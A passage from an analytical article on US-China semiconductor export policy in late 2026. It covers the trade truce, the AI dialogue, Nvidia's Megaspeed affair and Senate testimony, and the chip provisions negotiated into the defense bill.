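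China has also suspended its near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension has a later deadline. On 24 November the commerce ministry extended it until 27 January, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The chip industry uses gallium and germanium. China announced the ban in December 2024, a day after the Biden administration put 140 companies on the Entity List, so Beijing has answered American chip controls with mineral controls before.

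Greer's statement was therefore accurate about chip licences, but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that export controls in general were not up for negotiation. The Affiliates Rule adds little to the controls on H200s and Blackwells, because those chips already need a licence for any buyer in China. It matters more for ordinary goods that need a licence only when the buyer is blacklisted. For example, while the rule is suspended, a supplier can ship an American vacuum pump without a licence to a subsidiary that is 60 per cent owned by a blacklisted Chinese chipmaker, provided no other control applies to the pump. If the rule returns, the supplier will have to apply to BIS for a licence. This part of the truce therefore affects China's ability to make chips more than its ability to buy them.

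The suspension also ties the Affiliates Rule, an American security measure, to China's October 2025 rare earth controls. If BIS restored the rule during the truce, China could respond by restoring its controls. American officials must now consider the risk of a rare earth shortage when they decide whether a blacklisted company's subsidiary should be able to buy American parts. Democrats had objected to this kind of bargain, though the three bills would not prevent it.

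The extension also gives blacklisted companies two more months to rearrange their ownership. Democratic senators had raised this risk when the suspension began. BIS may change the rule before it takes effect again, and said it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking.

The truce did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls. BIS issued its rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers on 16 November, two days before Trump and Xi were due at another summit in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. Four days after the rule was issued, Greer said the United States was complying with the truce. The rule would have broken any promise Trump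 made Xi in September to freeze the chip controls, just before they met again, so it is good evidence that he made no such promise. It supports Greer's account better than the lack of any mention of a promise in the official documents does.

### The same answer in May

After Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Greer had also denied that chip controls were discussed, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*.

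At about the same time, news outlets reported that the Commerce Department had licensed H200 sales to some Chinese companies, and the records that Mast released in November confirm that approvals were under way. BIS didn't need China's agreement to issue the licences. American policy on what China could buy was changing a great deal around the time of the summit, even though officials said they hadn't discussed it there.

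The topics negotiators discuss are therefore a poor guide to what China will be able to buy a few months later. Greer's statements in May and September suggest that Trump was not openly trading chip licences for Chinese concessions, but they can't show whether he approved licences or held back penalties to keep relations smooth.

Some evidence suggests that the Trump administration did hold back. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that may have exposed almost every American's phone data, because officials feared for the trade deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument in November 2026 against penalties for companies suspected of smuggling chips. Congress would find such restraint harder to challenge than a written concession, because there would be no text to object to.

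### What the AI dialogue has done since

After the May summit, China announced an AI dialogue without saying when it would begin, and the United States did not immediately confirm it. The September agreement set a date in November and added the incident channel.

The presidents had different reasons for wanting to talk. Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A channel for warnings suited both because it doesn't require either country to slow down or regulate its developers.

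Bessent explained the plan in a New York speech on 10 November, the week before the Shenzhen meeting. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to protect both countries against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected officials to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Each side would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident involving its models.

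A week later, the governments' public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The threshold for an alert matters because a government that reports an incident also reveals something about its strongest models and how well it controls them. If each side decides for itself which incidents are serious enough to report, both have a reason to stay quiet about anything short of an emergency.

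Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November. After returning, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers many more decisions but sounds weaker, since an officer who takes a few seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is still involved. Each country would also find it very hard to check what happens inside the other's command posts.

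In September Beijing agreed to the dialogue without any announced US concession on chips, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep such talks separate from chip controls. But China had so far agreed only to talk and to set up a channel. It would find inspections of its data centres much harder to accept, and would be most likely to demand chips in exchange for those.

### How analysts judged the summit

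The visit produced no breakthrough, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw it favourably. He told the Associated Press that the new working groups, military talks and crisis channels could make relations "more durable and institutionalized", so that stability would depend less on how well the two leaders got on.

Holland and Brunnstrom (2026) were more sceptical. In *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, they describe three days of personal diplomacy that left the main differences over trade, AI, Taiwan and Iran unresolved. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) also lists competition over technology among the unresolved questions. The first test of Wang's view will be whether the working groups survive a serious dispute. In the weeks after the summit, they were too new to have faced one.

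Opinions also differed on whether a two-month extension was useful. China's commerce ministry said it would give companies a "relatively stable and predictable policy environment", according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) calls the result for companies "a familiar form of instability", because it leaves decisions on tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions to the next round of talks. The second description is better, at least for exporters, because an American supplier who agreed in October to deliver parts to a blacklisted company's subsidiary in February could not know whether the sale would need a licence by then.

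Before the visit, the conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) had proposed a stricter test, urging Trump to keep American leverage over technology rather than trade it for "tactical stability", and to judge the summit by what China did afterwards. As far as anyone has shown, Trump conceded nothing on chips, but he did extend the concession on the Affiliates Rule. He got limited benefits in return. A year after Busan, American imports of rare earths were still almost 75 per cent below their level before the Chinese restrictions, according to an analysis by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin reported in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026).

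The shortage persists because exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven elements that China restricted in April 2025. These elements include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. The truce protects American companies from additional controls but keeps the April 2025 restrictions, which were already hurting them.

On 20 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, Greer said the two governments had not agreed to extend the truce beyond 10 January, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). He said China would have to ship rare earths faster and in larger quantities before Washington considered an extension. If BIS does nothing before 10 January, the suspension will end and the Affiliates Rule will take effect again.

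## What happened to the bills after Xi left?

By the first week of December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three chip bills in the final defense bill and had won approval from the last committee chairman they needed. Neither chamber had yet voted on the defense bill. The chip bills had barely moved in the weeks after Xi's visit, but in November an election removed one reason for delay, and a scandal at Nvidia weakened the bills' main opponent.

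### The elections

As of October, the House had passed its defense bill, listed as H.R. 8800 in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, but the Senate had not yet debated its own. The chip bills were still in the Senate manager's amendment on 9 November, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

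Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. Republican leaders no longer had to worry about dividing their party just before an election. They had until 3 January to pass the bills, after which the sponsors would have to start again under a Democratic majority, with Warren in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee. Warren promised in December to fight for limits on AI development in general in the new Congress, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). If the White House defeated the bills in 2026, it might therefore face stricter ones in 2027.

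Democrats also had reasons not to wait. Trump could veto a separate chip bill with little political risk, and the next defense bill would probably not become law until December 2027.

### How the Megaspeed affair changed the politics

In early November, news outlets reported that Huang had been in a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China, which Beijing denied. By 12 November he had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Reuters reported. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied giving her any sensitive or confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy.

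These reports made it harder for a lawmaker to take Nvidia's side, though they added no evidence on how many chips reach China. The Straits Times reported that a former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for months called it the biggest opponent of the Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. The company already had poor credibility on smuggling because, until the Justice Department brought smuggling cases in 2025, it had argued that there was none.

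Warren and Banks said in a joint statement on 9 November that the affair made their concerns "even more urgent" and that Congress should pass the Overwatch Act in the defense bill. In March, they had asked the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China. Bill Foster, the Democrat who introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act with Huizenga, also called on Congress to finish the legislation.

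House Speaker Mike Johnson's support mattered more, because House leaders can keep a provision out of the final bill. On 12 November he told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", though he did not promise to accept any particular text. His remarks suggested that the bills would not be dropped as quietly as the GAIN AI Act was in 2025, when the House had no such provision to defend.

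By then, Reuters reported, lawmakers were promoting four bills: the three in the Senate package and the Remote Access Security Act. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out of the Commerce Department. A growing number of lawmakers blamed him for the administration's refusal to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies.

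Opponents now had to make their case without appearing to defend Nvidia. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt wanted lawmakers to leave the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Calling for a "clean" bill was one way for members to oppose the measures on procedural grounds. But Congress routinely adds unrelated measures to the defense bill, so the principle has few consistent defenders.

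Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bills, thought the remaining obstacle was the White House. He told Reuters that siding with Nvidia against Congress would hurt the administration after everything that had come out. The White House did not comment on the bills.

### What did the White House want?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to giving an answer after he returned from the Shenzhen summit. He told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and "the remote access has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He was presumably referring to the BIS rule of 16 November on foreign data centres.

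Only weeks earlier, Bessent had pressed Lutnick to act against Megaspeed. He could want tougher enforcement of the existing rules without wanting Congress to write new ones. His argument is strongest for Blackwell sales to China, which BIS was already refusing. It is weaker for the Chip Security Act, because BIS had no general system for checking where exported chips were. It also doesn't address the sponsors' main reason for wanting a statute, which is that BIS can withdraw its own rules.

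The administration then helped Huang get his job back. Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). Nvidia said in its announcement that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" (Simons, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back as NVIDIA CEO*). Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

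This probably made it harder for the White House to fight the bills openly, because doing so would have looked like a second favour to Huang. It did not persuade Republicans in Congress to drop the subject. *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, from the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, describes many of them joining Democrats in supporting tighter rules.

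### What Huang told the Senate

House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee for nearly four hours. The committee's hearing notice, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, lists him as the only witness.

Huang admitted to Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the smuggling happened after manufacturers had built the chips into computers and sold them to data centres and cloud companies. He had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

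In his written testimony, he said more narrowly that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. A company could truthfully say this even if it had never looked very hard for diversion.

Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's data centres show how little an inspection may settle. Republican senator Mike Rounds asked Huang why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and Huang said the inspections had raised concerns. He said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff examine some of the equipment, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Yet he also told Warren that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

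Huang could hold both views, since a customer may have innocent reasons for keeping visitors away from its equipment. But BIS would want to know when an exporter is worried enough to stop selling to a customer. Even Cotton's stricter version of the Chip Security Act might not have made Nvidia report a mere suspicion like this one.

Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to customers linked to the Chinese military. Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and that knowing who they were was "a real problem". His answer points to a weakness in the January rule on H200 sales, which relies on exporters' declarations about users. If Nvidia can't find out who uses its chips after a sale, its certifications depend on what buyers tell it.

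Warren wanted to know whether the government had investigated properly. Huang did not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling, and to his knowledge law enforcement had not asked him to keep or hand over records. The same day, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That statement is less reassuring if investigators never interviewed Huang, though they may have gathered evidence elsewhere. Scott said the committee would demand that Nvidia preserve its records.

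### Did Nvidia drop its opposition?

Banks thought Nvidia had reversed its position on his bill. He told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it the year before, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

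The exchange is not a clear endorsement, and Huang's written testimony doesn't mention any of the bills. He writes that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. But one of his listed principles is that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. That is close to the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had helped to defeat.

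His position on sales to China had changed less. When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, pressed him, he said that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government allowed it. She called this "totally unacceptable", though the Overwatch Act would not rule out such sales.

Nvidia's policy on tracking had changed more clearly. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Huang told senators that it could help verify the identity and location of chips beyond Nvidia's immediate customers, but that not every customer or country would accept it.

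ITI, the lobby group that Nvidia belongs to, had warned that tracking would drive foreign buyers away. Huang's remark partly supports that warning, but Nvidia was now willing to take the risk with at least one group of customers. Nvidia may benefit from a law that also covered AMD, because customers could not avoid tracking by switching to AMD.

Nvidia also had less to lose from the Overwatch Act than before, because it could not sell Blackwell chips to China anyway and had stopped shipping H200s there in November. This may help explain why Huang didn't attack the bills in front of a hostile committee, though it doesn't show that Nvidia wanted them to pass.

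Huang told senators about other changes inside the company. Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up a committee to oversee export controls. He argued that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government. Ricketts, the sponsor of the MATCH Act, told Huang that he didn't believe "a single word" and called for the Senate committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

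### The subpoena for Lutnick

Lutnick was expected to testify on 17 December but had indicated that he might not come. After Huang finished, Republican senator Thom Tillis asked the committee to authorise a subpoena. CBS News reported that the committee approved it by voice vote, to take effect only if Lutnick failed to attend. Tillis added that he was responding to Lutnick's reluctance with "two more holds", meaning he would delay two more nominees for Commerce Department jobs.

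Lutnick had already written on X that day that he would attend the public hearing. His testimony might come too late to affect the wording of the bills, since leaders expected to publish the defense package well before the hearing. It would still affect how the Commerce Department applied them, because he would have to explain publicly why the department had not listed Megaspeed.

### What the negotiators changed

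The bills had lacked only Scott's approval. The Senate Banking Committee, which he chairs, is responsible for export controls, and leaders assembling a defense bill normally ask the relevant chairmen to accept measures from outside the armed services committees. Scott signalled his support for the bills for the first time on the morning of the hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, Bloomberg reported, and the package was due as early as that week.

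The leaders had not published the final text by 4 December, so the last column of the table relies on Faisal's summary. The exact wording could still change how some of these provisions work.

| Provision | Earlier versions | Reported compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Two-year ban, cut to 18 months in the Senate package | Ban of at least 18 months |
| Weaker chips, such as the H200 | 30-day wait in both chambers' texts; Mast's also let Congress pass a resolution to block a sale | 30 days for Congress to block a licence |
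| Chips rented abroad | Mainly in the separate Remote Access Security Act | Provisions on remote access, supported by Republican senator Dave McCormick |
| Tracking exported chips | Location checks on every covered chip in Cotton's bill; any suitable method in Huizenga's | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Time for allies to align | 150 days in the Senate; 240 in the House | 150 days |
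| Repairs to restricted machines in China | Licence required, with a policy of refusal, in the Senate; a less clear standard in the House | American permission required, but no outright ban |

The tracking provision seems closer to Huizenga's version than to Cotton's. Inventory monitoring could mean no more than a yearly count by an inspector, and dummy servers might fool the inspector.

Congress's power to "block" H200 licences may also be weaker than it sounds. Under Mast's text, lawmakers would need to pass a joint resolution, which Trump could veto. The compromise would give Congress more practical control only if the negotiators had found another way for it to stop a sale.

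The servicing change could matter most to China's chipmakers. Faisal describes it as replacing a ban with a requirement to get permission, but the Senate bill already provided for licences, although officials would have had a policy of refusing them. The negotiators probably removed or softened that policy. If so, BIS could decide case by case whether ASML's engineers may realign a lithography machine in Shanghai. It could allow repairs on older production lines while refusing them at the most advanced factories.

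That would protect some of ASML's service income, but ASML would still need Washington's permission, so it would not resolve the Dutch government's objection to American law governing Dutch exports. It would also let Trump offer Xi repair licences as a new concession in trade talks, as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule had been.

### How could the White House still stop or weaken the measures?

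As of early December, the White House had neither endorsed the bills nor publicly threatened to veto them. After Huang's hearing, White House spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that the most advanced chips "must go to U.S. SI innovators, not Chinese shell companies". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. A ban on Blackwell sales would fit that statement, but Middleton did not commit the president to signing one, and the quoted remarks don't address H200 licences.

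The easiest way to stop the measures was to persuade leaders to remove them before publishing the defense bill's text. That had worked against the GAIN AI Act, but it would be harder in 2026 because the Speaker and Scott were both on record and Nvidia's reputation was damaged. After publication, opponents could probably defeat the chip provisions only by voting down the whole bill.

The defense bill could also fail or stall for other reasons. It had needed 60 votes in the Senate in July and probably would again. Most Democrats wanted the chip measures, but they might still demand changes elsewhere in the bill. If the dispute lasted beyond 3 January, the chip measures would lapse with the rest of the bill.

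A late bill would also strengthen Trump's position. If Congress sent him the defense bill on 14 December, his ten days to sign or veto it would end on the 25th, leaving both houses more than a week to override a veto. If it reached him on 23 December or later, the ten days would run past the end of the old Congress. Trump could then kill the bill by not signing it, known as a pocket veto, and Congress would have no chance to override him. He would still have to explain why he was rejecting a defense bill during a war.

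Banks wanted the Senate to move quickly. In remarks at a defense forum, which his office released on 6 December, he said that Huang's hearing had shown why Congress must pass the legislation "now". He also claimed that over 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China, slightly overstating the results of the Ronald Reagan Institute survey he cited. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that 57 per cent supported strict limits on such sales when asked directly, while 36 per cent opposed them. In response to a different question, about the aims of semiconductor trade policy, 64 per cent favoured keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI.

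If Trump signed the bill, his administration could still weaken the measures when it applied them. Commerce would write the tracking rules. If the final text kept Huizenga's waiver, it could also suspend them after notifying Congress. Officials could grant repair licences generously. If the final text kept the Senate's trigger for the MATCH Act, they could avoid imposing controls on an ally's machines by never certifying that talks had failed.
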